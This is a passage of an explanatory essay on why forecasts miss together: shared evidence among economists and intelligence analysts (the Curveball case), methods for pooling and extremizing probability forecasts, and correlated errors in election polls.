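The forecasts are also average growth rates, not probabilities of recession. Suppose warning signs raise the chance of recession from 12% to 35%. The best forecast of growth then falls but probably stays above zero, because continued growth is still more likely. If the signs are never stronger than that, a panel that reads every one correctly will still miss nearly all recessions by this measure. An and colleagues report that by October of the year before, forecasters had lowered their growth forecasts for 134 of the 153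 recessions, but not below zero.

Forecast revisions across all years, good and bad, do point to a mistake. When forecasters cut a country's growth forecast by one point between October and the following April, they typically cut it by another 0.35 points by the next October. They could have made part of that second cut earlier. In recession years, the average private forecast was still two points too high in April, after a cut of about 2.8 points since October. Cutting it by a further 0.35 points for each point already cut would have removed about one of those two points. This is a rough calculation that ignores how much the pattern varies from country to country.

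Within the recession year, forecasters were probably too slow. For forecasts made a year ahead, the record doesn't show either that they overlooked anything or that recessions are unforeseeable. An and colleagues leave the cause open.

Two findings count against the popular explanation that forecasters see trouble coming and keep quiet. Loungani quotes the private forecaster Gary Shilling as saying that "whistle-blowers are unemployable". First, economists missed strong booms too, although nobody loses customers by predicting good times. Second, when private forecasters did predict a recession a year ahead, they were right five times out of 13, and I would expect a better record from people who speak up only when they're sure.

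The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which doesn't depend on private customers, missed 147 of the 153 recessions at the same date. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the IMF's errors have a correlation above 0.9 with those of private forecasters. Loungani suggests that the two groups may draw on each other's forecasts and on those of governments.

### The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022

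In May 2021 a survey of 36 private forecasters gave a median forecast of 2.3% for that year's US core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. The group put the chance of core inflation above 4% at 0.5%. It was 4.5%, according to the South China Morning Post's *US inflation hits 39-year high*. None of the 18 officials who set US interest rates had expected more than 2.5%.

Forecasts missed the inflation surge worldwide. Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, found that from early 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, inflation was about 1.8 points higher than the IMF had predicted one quarter earlier. They then separated what economists could explain afterwards from what they could have known beforehand.

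In hindsight, the 2021 errors arose partly because demand recovered faster than expected and strained supply chains, households switched from services to goods, and employers struggled to fill vacancies. None of this was clear in January 2021, when the IMF made the forecasts. On this evidence alone, the surge would count as a shared surprise.

But governments had already announced their pandemic spending by the end of 2020. Among 34 advanced economies, each extra 10% of GDP in announced stimulus went with a core inflation error about 0.7 percentage points larger. Forecasters already had this information and it predicted their errors, which is the test for a mistake. However, the result disappears without Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, and its sign reverses with another measure of stimulus. Stimulus also didn't predict errors in growth forecasts, so Koch and Noureldin think forecasters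 misjudged how tight supply was more than how much the spending would boost activity.

The persistence of the errors is better evidence of a mistake. The IMF's underprediction grew from the second quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2022, even as it raised its forecasts. By then forecasters knew their earlier forecasts had been too low, yet their new ones were too low again. In 21 of 54 countries, revisions predicted errors as Coibion and Gorodnichenko describe. But those regressions cover 2011 to 2022, which includes the surge, and because the 54 countries went through the same pandemic, their results are much closer to one test than to 54. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 also added a real surprise.

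It therefore remains unclear whether the start of the surge was a surprise or a mistake, but the slow response to it looks like a mistake. In *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge* (2023), Koch and Noureldin conclude that large stimulus combined with supply constraints should have shifted the risks upward. The panel gave inflation above 4% a 0.5% chance, so a forecaster who had given it 10% would have assigned 20 times the panel's probability to what happened. That is fairly strong evidence that the panel was overconfident, though weaker than the ratio suggests, because people went back to this forecast after it failed, and among thousands of forecasts some events with a 0.5% chance will happen.

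### The US recession that did not come in 2023

In late 2022 most private forecasters expected a US recession within a year, but the economy grew in every quarter of 2023. Forecasters usually make the opposite error, failing to predict recessions that do happen. This episode alone is very weak evidence that the forecasters made a shared mistake.

Suppose the panel put the chance of recession at 65% and no recession came. That outcome had a 35% chance if the panel's number was right, and a 65% chance if the right number was 35%. It is less than twice as likely in the second case, so someone who began with even odds that the panel was badly wrong should end at 65%. Ten unrelated forecasts of 65% that produced only three recessions would be stronger evidence, because that result is about 12 times as likely if the right number was 35% each time.

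Ten unrelated recessions are hard to find. The San Francisco Fed (2002) noted that one country's recent history contains too few recessions for reliable statistics, which is why Loungani combined many countries. But combining countries adds fewer unrelated recessions than the total count, because 40 of the 153 recessions that An and colleagues counted fell in 2009, in the same global crisis.

Adding other forecasts for the same year has the same problem. In June 2023 the median Federal Reserve official projected core inflation of 3.9% for the end of the year, with projections ranging from 3.6% to 4.5%. The result was 3.2%, below every projection, as Addis Fortune reported. Forecasters were too pessimistic about both growth and inflation. If supply recovered faster than they expected, that would explain both errors, and the two misses would be hardly more evidence than one.

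## Shared evidence: why an average gives too much weight to what everyone knows

Economists who forecast inflation mostly read the same official statistics, and each also uses information the others haven't seen, such as what a few local firms plan to charge next year. The statistics are shared evidence, and the firms' plans are private evidence, meaning information that only one or very few forecasters have used. Averaging the forecasts can give too much weight to the shared evidence, even if the forecasters are unbiased and haven't spoken to each other, because the shared evidence influences every forecast while each piece of private evidence influences only one or very few.

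### Ten forecasters with eleven measurements

Ten people want to know the length of a field. A surveyor has measured it once and sent all ten the result, and each of them then measures it once alone. The errors in the eleven measurements are unrelated, centre on zero and have a variance of 1. Nobody knows anything else about the field, so the best each person can do is report the midpoint between the surveyor's figure and their own, which has an error variance of 0.5.

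The average of the ten reports gives the surveyor's figure a weight of 1/2, because it makes up half of every report, and gives each private measurement a weight of 1/20. The best estimate is the plain average of all eleven measurements, which gives each a weight of 1/11. Squaring the weights and adding them up gives the error variances:

average of the ten reports: (1/2)² + 10 × (1/20)² = 0.275

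average of the eleven measurements: 11 × (1/11)² = 0.091

Averaging the reports therefore gives three times the squared error of the best estimate from the same evidence. Adding more people barely helps, because it reduces only the 0.025 that comes from private measurements. Even the average of a million people's reports would be no more accurate than the average of four measurements.

The formula for correlated errors also gives 0.275. Any two reports have an error correlation of 0.5, so ten are worth 1.82 independent ones, and dividing a single report's expected squared error of 0.5 by 1.82 gives 0.275. But the formula only describes the error from averaging the reports, and the panel has far more information than that average uses. If the ten forecasters shared their measurements, everyone would report the average of all eleven. Their errors would then be identical and the effective number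 of forecasters would drop to 1, yet the pooled forecast would have about a third of its previous squared error.

Changing the weights on the reports wouldn't help, because the reports are interchangeable and equal weights are already best. Knowing the surveyor's figure does help. Suppose it is 102 metres and the reports average 101. The private measurements must then average 100, and the best estimate is (102 + 10 × 100)/11, or about 100.2. That is the average report moved away from the surveyor's figure by 9/11 of the gap between them. (When nobody outside the panel knows the shared figure, asking forecasters what they expect the others to say can sometimes reveal it.)

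*The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast* (Kim, Lim and Shaw, 2001) shows that the mean forecast of company earnings also gives too much weight to what analysts know in common, and that adding a positive multiple of the mean's latest change to the current mean gives a more precise summary. The previous mean corresponds roughly to the surveyor's figure, because it reflects what the analysts already knew.

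### Where the missing weight goes

In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, the statistician Ville Satopää thinks it isn't quite accurate to say that an average counts shared evidence too many times. The five dice under the cloth show why. Both forecasters would put the total at 17.5 without looking. This time both see the first die, one also sees the second, and the other also sees the third.

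All three of those dice show 6. Each forecaster has seen 12 points and adds 3.5 for each of the three dice they haven't seen, so both forecasts and their average are 22.5. Someone who had seen all three sixes would forecast 25. The average counts the shared six in full but each private six as 4.75, because one forecaster knows it is a 6 and the other assumes 3.5. It therefore gives too much weight to 3.5, which is what both forecasters expected from each die before looking.

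The two accounts fit different kinds of evidence. The eleven measurements are all readings of one length, so giving less weight to the private ones means giving more to the surveyor's figure. Each die is a separate part of the total, so weight on the shared die doesn't reduce the weight on the private ones. In both examples, private evidence gets too little weight and the pooled forecast stays too close to something everyone had in common.

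If only the two forecasts are known, the best linear correction in the dice example is to multiply the average's distance from 17.5 by 4/3, which gives 24.2. This counts the shared die at 4/3 of its proper weight and each private die at 2/3. Satopää argues that overcounting the shared evidence on purpose can be worthwhile because it recovers some of the private evidence. He also explains that averaging did so well with Galton's ox because the visitors were all looking at the same animal, so they had little private evidence for the average to underweight.

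### Two forecasters who both say 75%

Two forecasters start from even odds on a yes/no question, and each moves to 75% after seeing one clue. If the clues are independent once the answer is known, the right pooled forecast is 90%, the same as for one forecaster who had both clues. If they saw the same clue, it is 75%. If half the strength of each forecaster's evidence is shared and half is private, it is about 84%.

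The reports are identical in all three cases, so the two numbers alone can't show which pooled forecast is right. The range of possible answers also widens quickly as the panel grows. If ten forecasters all say 75%, the right pooled forecast could be anywhere from 75% to 99.998%.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, make the same point with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads. Each should give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. The pooled forecast should also be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips.

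When both forecasters say 75%, every kind of average gives 75%, including the median and the mean of log-odds. Satopää proves a more general result for calibrated forecasters who each have a finite amount of information. A pooling rule does not make full use of the information in their forecasts if, whenever they disagree, it gives a value strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts.

### The partial information framework

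Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar propose the partial information framework, in which each forecaster uses some part of the available information and reports the correct probability given that part. Forecasts in this framework differ only because forecasters use different information, so pooling means combining that information. Averaging is the natural remedy under a different model, in which each forecaster perceives an event's true probability with some random error.

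In this setup, the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident. Forecasters who know more can move further from the base rate, the share of such events that happen, so their forecasts vary more from question to question. Someone with the whole panel's information would therefore give forecasts at least as varied as those of its best-informed member, but averaging makes forecasts less varied. For example, when the two forecasters with separate clues both say 75%, their average is also 75%, but the event happens 90% of the time.

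To turn the framework into numbers, Satopää and his co-authors imagine the evidence as a large pool of tiny items, each of which counts for or against the event. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the items and works out the chance that the total is positive. The model then needs two quantities, which are the share of the pool that each forecaster uses and the share of that evidence that any other forecaster also uses. For two forecasters who each use 30% of the pool and both say 75%, the formula gives:

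| Overlap between their evidence | Right pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 20% | 91% |
| None | 96% |

The last figure is 96% rather than 90% because each item in the pool, like each die, helps decide the outcome instead of just being a clue to it. Knowing that forecasters share no evidence is not enough to determine the right answer.

In the model, the right pooled forecast is further from 50% when the panel is larger, its members know more or they draw on more varied sources. It is closer to 50% when they work together or the question is hard. The model implies only that a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt, so extremizing can still make the forecast worse on a particular question.

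### How to extremize, and away from what

The usual correction multiplies the log-odds of the pooled forecast by a constant, often called *a*. Setting *a* = 2 turns a forecast of 75% into 90%, which is right for two forecasters with separate clues. If they have the same evidence, the forecast should stay at 75%, so *a* should be 1. In examples like this, the right constant lies between 1 and the number of forecasters.

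Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give a second argument for extremizing, based on random error rather than evidence. If the right forecast is 99%, random error can push a forecaster's estimate down a long way but up by only one point, so the mean of many such forecasts is too low. The median is unaffected because errors are still equally likely to fall on either side. A forecaster who says 60% and knows that others have information she lacks is right to be cautious, but if everyone is cautious for that reason, both the mean and the median will be too cautious.

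Most extremizing pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is correct only if half of such events happen. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the pooled forecast should be above 30%. If two of them say 30% because of separate clues, the pooled forecast should be 42%. Pushing the average away from 50% with *a* = 2 lowers it to 16%.

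The same idea applies to quantities, which have no 0 or 1 to push toward. Multiplying the average's distance from 17.5 in the dice example was extremizing in this sense. This is harder to do for unusual events, because forecasters often disagree about the base rate or about which past events should count toward it.

### What a geopolitical tournament showed

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament among five university-based groups. The agency asked them 100 to 150 questions a year about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and scored them with the Brier score, clearly won.

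Baron and colleagues used the project's first year, in which 1,973 people forecast 102 questions and each person attempted 47 on average. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by self-reported expertise. They found the value of *a* that gave the lowest Brier score over 80 yes/no questions.

| Forecasters and pooling method | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
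| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing cut the mean's score by 21% for the half who claimed more expertise and by 29% for the half who claimed less. These figures somewhat overstate the gain, because Baron and colleagues chose *a* using the same questions on which they measured it. The median also needed extremizing, so the squeeze at the ends of the scale can't be the whole explanation. After extremizing, the half who claimed less expertise did better than the other half. That would make sense if their evidence was more varied and each of them had allowed for how much they didn't know.

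An average may need to be made more extreme because calibrated forecasters have different evidence, or because forecasters with the same evidence are underconfident. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their forecasters were too cautious, not cautious enough or appropriately cautious.

Comparing people who work together with people who work alone tests the effect of overlap more directly. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project put some forecasters into teams that shared information and discussed their reasons, and grouped its top performers, the "super-forecasters", into elite teams. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar report that the average forecast of a team of super-forecasters often needs little or no extremizing, whereas extremizing generally improved the project's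 averages. The framework predicts this, because members of a team that has talked everything through have already combined their evidence, as the ten people in the field example would have done by reading out their measurements.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because super-forecasters are more skilled than other people as well as better connected to one another. For the wider project, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, lists working in a team among the main predictors of accuracy. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyses the tournament data with a model of each person's underlying ability and questions whether teams and training improved that ability. Whether or not they did, an average of teammates' forecasts could need little extremizing.

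Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also tested a pooling rule based on their model, using 44 super-forecasters and 123 questions from the second year. The rule estimates overlap from the forecasts themselves, since people with the same evidence tend to give similar forecasts and people with more evidence tend to give forecasts further from 50%. It needs no record of past questions. It scored 0.123, against 0.132 for the mean and 0.128 for the mean of log-odds. Someone who knew in advance that 23 of the 123 events would happen, and forecast 19% every time, would have scored 0.152. The improvement of about 7% over the mean is weak evidence with only 123 questions, and the test was meant only as a simple demonstration.

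### A case that defeats every simple rule

The philosopher Toby Ord devised an example in which pooling fails. A dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and gives one card each to Ann, Bob and Carl. The highest card wins. Ann and Bob each look at their own card and privately write down the chance that Carl will win. Both write 50%.

Suppose one of Ann, Bob and Carl holds the king, and Ann and Bob, who have each seen only their own card, both forecast a 50% chance that Carl has it. Either would have forecast 0% if they held the king themselves, so Carl must have it, and the right pooled forecast is 100%. Any average of the two forecasts is 50%, and pushing that average away from 50% leaves it unchanged. Pushing it away from the base rate of 1/3 by a typical factor of 1.7 on the log-odds scale raises it only to 62%. Someone can work out the answer from the two forecasts only if they know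 the rules of the game and how the cards were dealt.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) looks for conditions that rule out such cases. The basic one is diminishing returns, meaning that the more evidence a pooler already has, the less each further forecaster's evidence reduces the expected squared error. The card game violates this condition. Always forecasting 1/3 gives an expected squared error of 0.222. Seeing Ann's card reduces this to 0.167, and then seeing Bob's reduces it to zero, so Bob's card reduces the error three times as much after Ann's as it would alone. Two people who watched the same coin flip satisfy the condition, because the second person's evidence adds nothing.

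Diminishing returns are not enough. Neyman and Roughgarden construct a panel that meets this condition, but whose forecasts usually reveal nothing because the members hold pieces of a code. For such a panel, no pooling rule can guarantee a better result than picking a member at random. They therefore use a stronger condition, projective substitutes, under which telling two groups of forecasters the same extra piece of evidence never makes it harder for one group to predict what the other would say.

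Under this condition, some pooling rules guarantee a minimum improvement on the prior, the forecast one would make with no evidence. The guarantee is expressed as a share of the improvement that someone with all the evidence would achieve. With five forecasters, following one at random achieves at least 20%, averaging them at least 34%, and pushing the average away from the prior by a suitable factor at least 41%. A real panel may do much better than these worst cases. If the pooler doesn't know the prior, no rule can guarantee more than 36%, so the plain average's guarantee is close to the best possible.

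Even under the stronger condition, no fixed amount of extremizing suits every panel. Suppose ten forecasters each see one of ten dice and predict the total, which they expected to be 35 before seeing a die. If they all saw the same die, their average needs no change. If each saw a different die, their average is only a tenth as far from 35 as it should be, so when the dice add up to 45, the average is 36. The plain average then gives only 19% of the possible improvement over predicting 35. Multiplying its distance from 35 by ten would fix this, but if the forecasters had all seen the same die, the result would be far worse than predicting 35. The best compromise multiplies the distance by about 1.8 and gives 33% of the possible improvement in both cases.

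For large panels, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor approaches 1.73. It comes from theory, not from tuning on past results. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) tested it on 899 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, applying it to log-odds although the theorem is about quantities. The mean of log-odds had a Brier score of 0.116. Pushing it away from 50% improved the score to 0.111, and pushing it away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved yes, improved it to 0.106. The last result is a little unfair because Sevilla knew the 36% only in hindsight.

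Without that hindsight, the gain was about 4%, compared with 21% to 29% in the tournament, where the researchers fitted the factor to the answers. Giving more weight to recent forecasts had already produced a larger gain, improving the Metaculus score from 0.130 to 0.116. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data, and that he strongly suspects a pooler should extremize less when forecasts are close together, since the forecasters probably know the same things. Ann and Bob, who agreed exactly, are an exception.

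## Many reports from one source: intelligence and geopolitical forecasts

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had got rid of them in the early 1990s. The agencies had relied mainly on one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. Almost a hundred reports were based on his account, which makes this an extreme case of shared evidence.

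The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) both traced how this happened. Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led the WMD Commission, which was a presidential commission.

### How Curveball's story spread

Curveball was a chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service passed his statements to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was truthful. The only American official who met him before the war did so to test whether he had been exposed to a biological agent, and noticed that he had a bad hangover.

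The story then moved from one document to the next, and the wording hardened:

| Date | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, which the agencies "cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | Paper by the CIA's weapons centre | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director's testimony to senators | "we know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
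| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgment | Iraq "has" mobile plants, according to multiple sources |

Officials assembled the biological section of the October estimate from four earlier documents, two of which the CIA had prepared for its director's testimony. Each new document looked like further support, but most of what it said about mobile plants came from Curveball. The WMD Commission found the same problem in the president's daily briefings, where a series of articles on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all had one source. A senior CIA officer who had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator thought it "no big deal", because he assumed there was other evidence.

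Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the plants exist and a 20% chance that the source is a fabricator. An honest source reports plants only if they exist, and a fabricator reports them either way. The first report is five times as likely if the plants exist as if they don't, so the analyst should raise the estimate from 50% to 83%. The estimate should still be 83% after the hundredth report, because a fabricator would also have kept talking. Reports from three unrelated sources, each with the same 20% chance of being a fabricator, would raise it above 99%. Further reports from one person help only if they contain details that someone can check.

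### What looked like confirmation

Three other people each provided one report that seemed to support Curveball's account. One was an asylum seeker who retracted his statement in October 2003. Another had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and had described mobile research laboratories rather than production plants. The Pentagon's intelligence service declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The commission calls all three sources problematic.

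Analysts also thought physical evidence supported the story. They found the sites Curveball had described on satellite images, and US contractors confirmed that his design would work. One way to test such evidence is to ask whether a liar's story would have passed the same check, and here it easily could have. A CIA officer argued at the time that the images showed only that Curveball had been to the sites, and an engineer can invent a plant that would work.

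One check did count against him. Images of a key site showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Once they explained contrary evidence this way, almost nothing could have changed their minds.

UN inspectors had found separate evidence in Iraqi notes from the mid-1990s about mobile fermentation, but it indicated only that Iraq had considered the idea. A biological weapons analyst at the State Department told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that without Curveball one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy components.

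After the invasion, US forces found two trailers, and the CIA cited them as evidence of a biological programme. Part of the support came from Curveball himself, who looked at photographs and picked out parts that he said resembled those in the plants he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

### Where agencies dissented

The agencies disagreed on some points. Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for rockets, not for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Air Force thought Iraq might use its small drones to deliver biological agents, but that this was not their most likely use. All these dissents were closer to the truth than the majority view. No agency dissented on biological or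 chemical weapons.

The difference may lie in what each agency could check. Energy Department experts knew centrifuges and could compare the tubes with known rockets. Nobody in Washington could question Curveball, and the CIA didn't pass on its officers' doubts about him to most analysts elsewhere. The other agencies' agreement about mobile plants therefore added little to the CIA's view. Agreement abroad was also weaker evidence than it seemed, since at least one other foreign service was receiving Curveball's reports too.

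Removing Curveball would not have fixed the whole estimate. The agencies also wrongly concluded that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, mainly because satellite images showed a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used when moving them. Both inquiries blame a shared presumption that Iraq was hiding active programmes. The WMD Commission ranks this presumption first among the causes even for the error about biological weapons, because it explains why analysts thought one unvetted source was enough. The effects of the presumption and of relying on Curveball are hard to separate completely, since he influenced assessments even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge, as the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported. But a shared source explains the belief in mobile plants much better than the error about chemical weapons.

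### Forecasts before Russia invaded Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many commentators and some European governments thought it unlikely. Few commentators gave probabilities, so it's hard to say how wrong they were as a group. Forecasting sites kept dated records. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* gives the history of the site's pooled forecast that Russia would invade in 2022:

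| Date | Probability | Brier score, given the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | 0.23 |
| 12 February 2022 | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February 2022 | 75% | 0.06 |

The forecast reached 89% shortly before the invasion. Metaculus says its forecasters thought an invasion more likely than many commentators did. The 35% forecast in December is not by itself evidence of a mistake.

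The final forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site was also 89%, for a question that required more than 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine. The 377 forecasters at Good Judgment Open finished at 100%, but their question closed on 23 February, so that figure is weak evidence of foresight. The three sites' forecasts are also not separate confirmations of one another, because their users followed the same news, including the same American warnings.

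It also wasn't obvious how to pool the forecasts on a single site. According to *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*, the median on Metaculus was 79% when the site's other pooled forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, was 65%, even though both came from the same people.

The US government had been warning of an invasion since late 2021. Its assessment rested on satellite images of troops gathering near Ukraine and on secret intelligence about Russian plans, including intercepted communications. Officials published their conclusions but withheld most of the evidence, and the Iraq estimate had given outsiders good reason not to take such conclusions on trust.

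Many sceptics could see the troops too, because commercial satellite images were public. They disagreed with those predicting an invasion about what Vladimir Putin would do with the troops. Thierry Burkhard, then France's most senior military officer, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected conquering Ukraine to be enormously costly and thought Russia had other options. The sceptics were right about the cost but wrong that it would stop him. They therefore mostly shared an assumption rather than a source. This is harder to call a mistake than trusting Curveball, because the best evidence against the assumption was secret.

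Forecasters who correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine were not necessarily right about how the war would go. *Ukraine Warcasting* reports that just after the invasion began, forecasters gave a 71% chance that at least three of six big cities would fall by 1 June. It suggests the figure was so high because they may have assumed the cities would stand or fall together. By 21 March, according to *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), the forecast was down to 53%, and the chance that Kyiv would fall by April had dropped in a week from 14% to 2%. Russia took two of the six cities, Mariupol and Kherson, which was one short of three, but a single near miss on a 71% forecast is weak evidence of a shared mistake.

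### Does another believer add anything?

Philosophers have asked a general version of the question that Curveball raises. If ten experts hold a view and two reject it, should someone who can't judge the matter side with the ten? Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that the numbers alone don't settle it. His argument has four steps:

1. A person's belief is evidence for a claim only if they would be more likely to hold it if the claim were true than if it were false.
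2. Once you have heard from one believer, a second adds evidence only if the same holds given what the first believes.
3. A follower who accepts whatever a leader says is certain to agree with the leader, whether the claim is true or false.
4. So the follower's agreement adds nothing, and neither does that of a thousand such followers.

Suppose a leader is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions whose answers are equally likely to be yes or no. When the leader says yes, there is an 80% chance that the answer is yes, no matter how many people copy the leader. If a second expert who is equally good and makes unrelated errors also says yes, the chance rises to 94%.

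The argument is valid, so the dispute is about step 3 and how often it applies. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A pure follower can add information, for example, by choosing a good leader. Suppose half of all leaders are right 90% of the time and the other half only 50%. If an unknown leader says yes, that answer is 70% likely to be right. If you then learn that the leader has a follower who follows only the good ones, it is 90% likely to be right, even though the follower has never thought about the question.

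Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that experts who rely on a colleague rarely do so blindly. They look for signs of error and would object if they found any. If a follower catches half of the leader's errors and never objects to a right answer, the follower is twice as likely to agree when the leader is right. That agreement raises the probability of a yes from 80% to 89%, compared with 94% for a separate expert. Goldman can accept this, because his conclusion covers only complete dependence.

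How much the followers' agreement adds depends on whether their checks are independent. If ten followers each catch half the errors independently, the leader is almost certainly right when they all agree. If all ten run the same check, they catch the same errors, and the probability that the leader is right stays at 89%. Many analysts checked Curveball's story, but mostly for whether it was detailed and technically plausible, and a competent liar can pass that test.

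Barnett (2019) later proposed asking how predictable the agreement was. On this view, if you could have been certain in advance that two people, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's belief, even if nobody copied anyone else. For example, two calculators of the same model will give the same answer to a sum, right or wrong, so the second is no check on the first.

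### How people treat repeated reports

In experiments, the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people discount repetition they can see. People estimated a number from several reports, some of which partly repeated the same information. Suppose four computers produce 100, 60, 60 and 60. You see the first number and its average with each of the others, so your reports are 100, 80, 80 and 80. The best estimate is 70, the mean of the original four numbers, which you can find by undoing the averages. Someone who treats the reports as separate will average them and get 85. Many people made this kind of error. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, note that Enke and Zimmermann think getting people to notice the repetition may fix it.

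Hossain and Okui themselves asked when people give related reports too much weight. Their subjects predicted the earnings of invented companies from ten forecasts each, and were paid according to how accurate they were. The errors in one group of forecasts were unrelated and had a variance of 500. The errors in the other group had a variance of 265, part of which was common to the whole group. Everyone was told exactly how this worked. If there were five forecasts in each group, the best weights would be:

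| Variance common to the second group | Best weight on that group | Weight if one ignores the common part |
|---|---|---|
| 250 of 265 | 28% | 65% |
| 15 of 265 | 61% | 65% |

People gave strongly related forecasts too much weight, as expected, but gave weakly related ones too little. Ignoring the relation can't by itself explain the underweighting. Hossain and Okui argue that people also underestimate how much random error each forecast contains, roughly as if they confused the standard deviation with the variance. Someone who made both mistakes would give the second group a weight of 58% in both rows, which is too high in the first row and slightly too low in the second.

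The subjects also saw the average prediction of everyone in the session, each of whom had received different forecasts. Their best response was to adopt that average, which already included their own prediction, but they gave their own prediction an extra weight of 19% to 26%. So the same people gave too much weight to related reports and too little to the predictions of others who had separate evidence.

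The subjects in the experiments had an easier task than readers of the 2002 Iraq estimate, because the subjects knew how the reports were related and the readers did not. Someone told of "multiple sources" can reason correctly and still be far too confident. People who know about the problem can still fail to correct for it. On the day of the 2016 US presidential election, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he and a colleague had updated their forecast without allowing for the correlation in early-voting tallies.

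## Shared methods: why election polls miss in the same direction

Unlike the reports that all came from Curveball, election polls are separate pieces of evidence, because each firm interviews its own sample. Yet in the US midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats beat their polling averages in 18 of 22 Senate races, and in each of the previous three presidential elections polls had overstated their support. Polls can miss in the same direction because pollsters face the same difficulties and handle them in similar ways.

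### How separate samples come to share an error

More than 90% of the people pollsters try to reach for an election poll don't take part. This doesn't bias the poll if those who answer would vote the same way as those who don't. But suppose a race is tied and Democrats are 10% more likely to answer than Republicans. About 52.4% of respondents will then be Democrats, and poll after poll will show them nearly five points ahead. Interviewing ten times as many people or averaging the polls won't remove this error.

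Pollsters try to correct such imbalances by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. If graduates make up half of a sample but only 40% of voters, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. Weighting fixes only the imbalances that pollsters weight for. If Democrats are more willing to answer than Republicans of the same age, sex and education, weighting by those traits leaves the error in place. Firms tend to weight by similar traits, so their polls tend to have similar errors.

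Many respondents also won't vote, so pollsters use a likely-voter model to estimate each person's chance of voting from stated intentions, past voting or both. They then drop the people who seem unlikely to vote or give them less weight. These models resemble one another too, so if a group votes in unexpectedly large numbers, most polls will have given it too little weight.

### How far polls miss beyond their stated margin

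A poll of 800 people usually comes with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. The true figure should fall within that margin 95% of the time, which implies a typical error of about 1.8 points. But the margin allows only for chance in drawing the sample, not for errors that come from who answers or who votes.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 US state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what the polls' stated margins of error imply.

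| Office | Typical error | Typical error from sampling alone | Results inside the 95% margin | Average error shared by polls of the same race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President, by state | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

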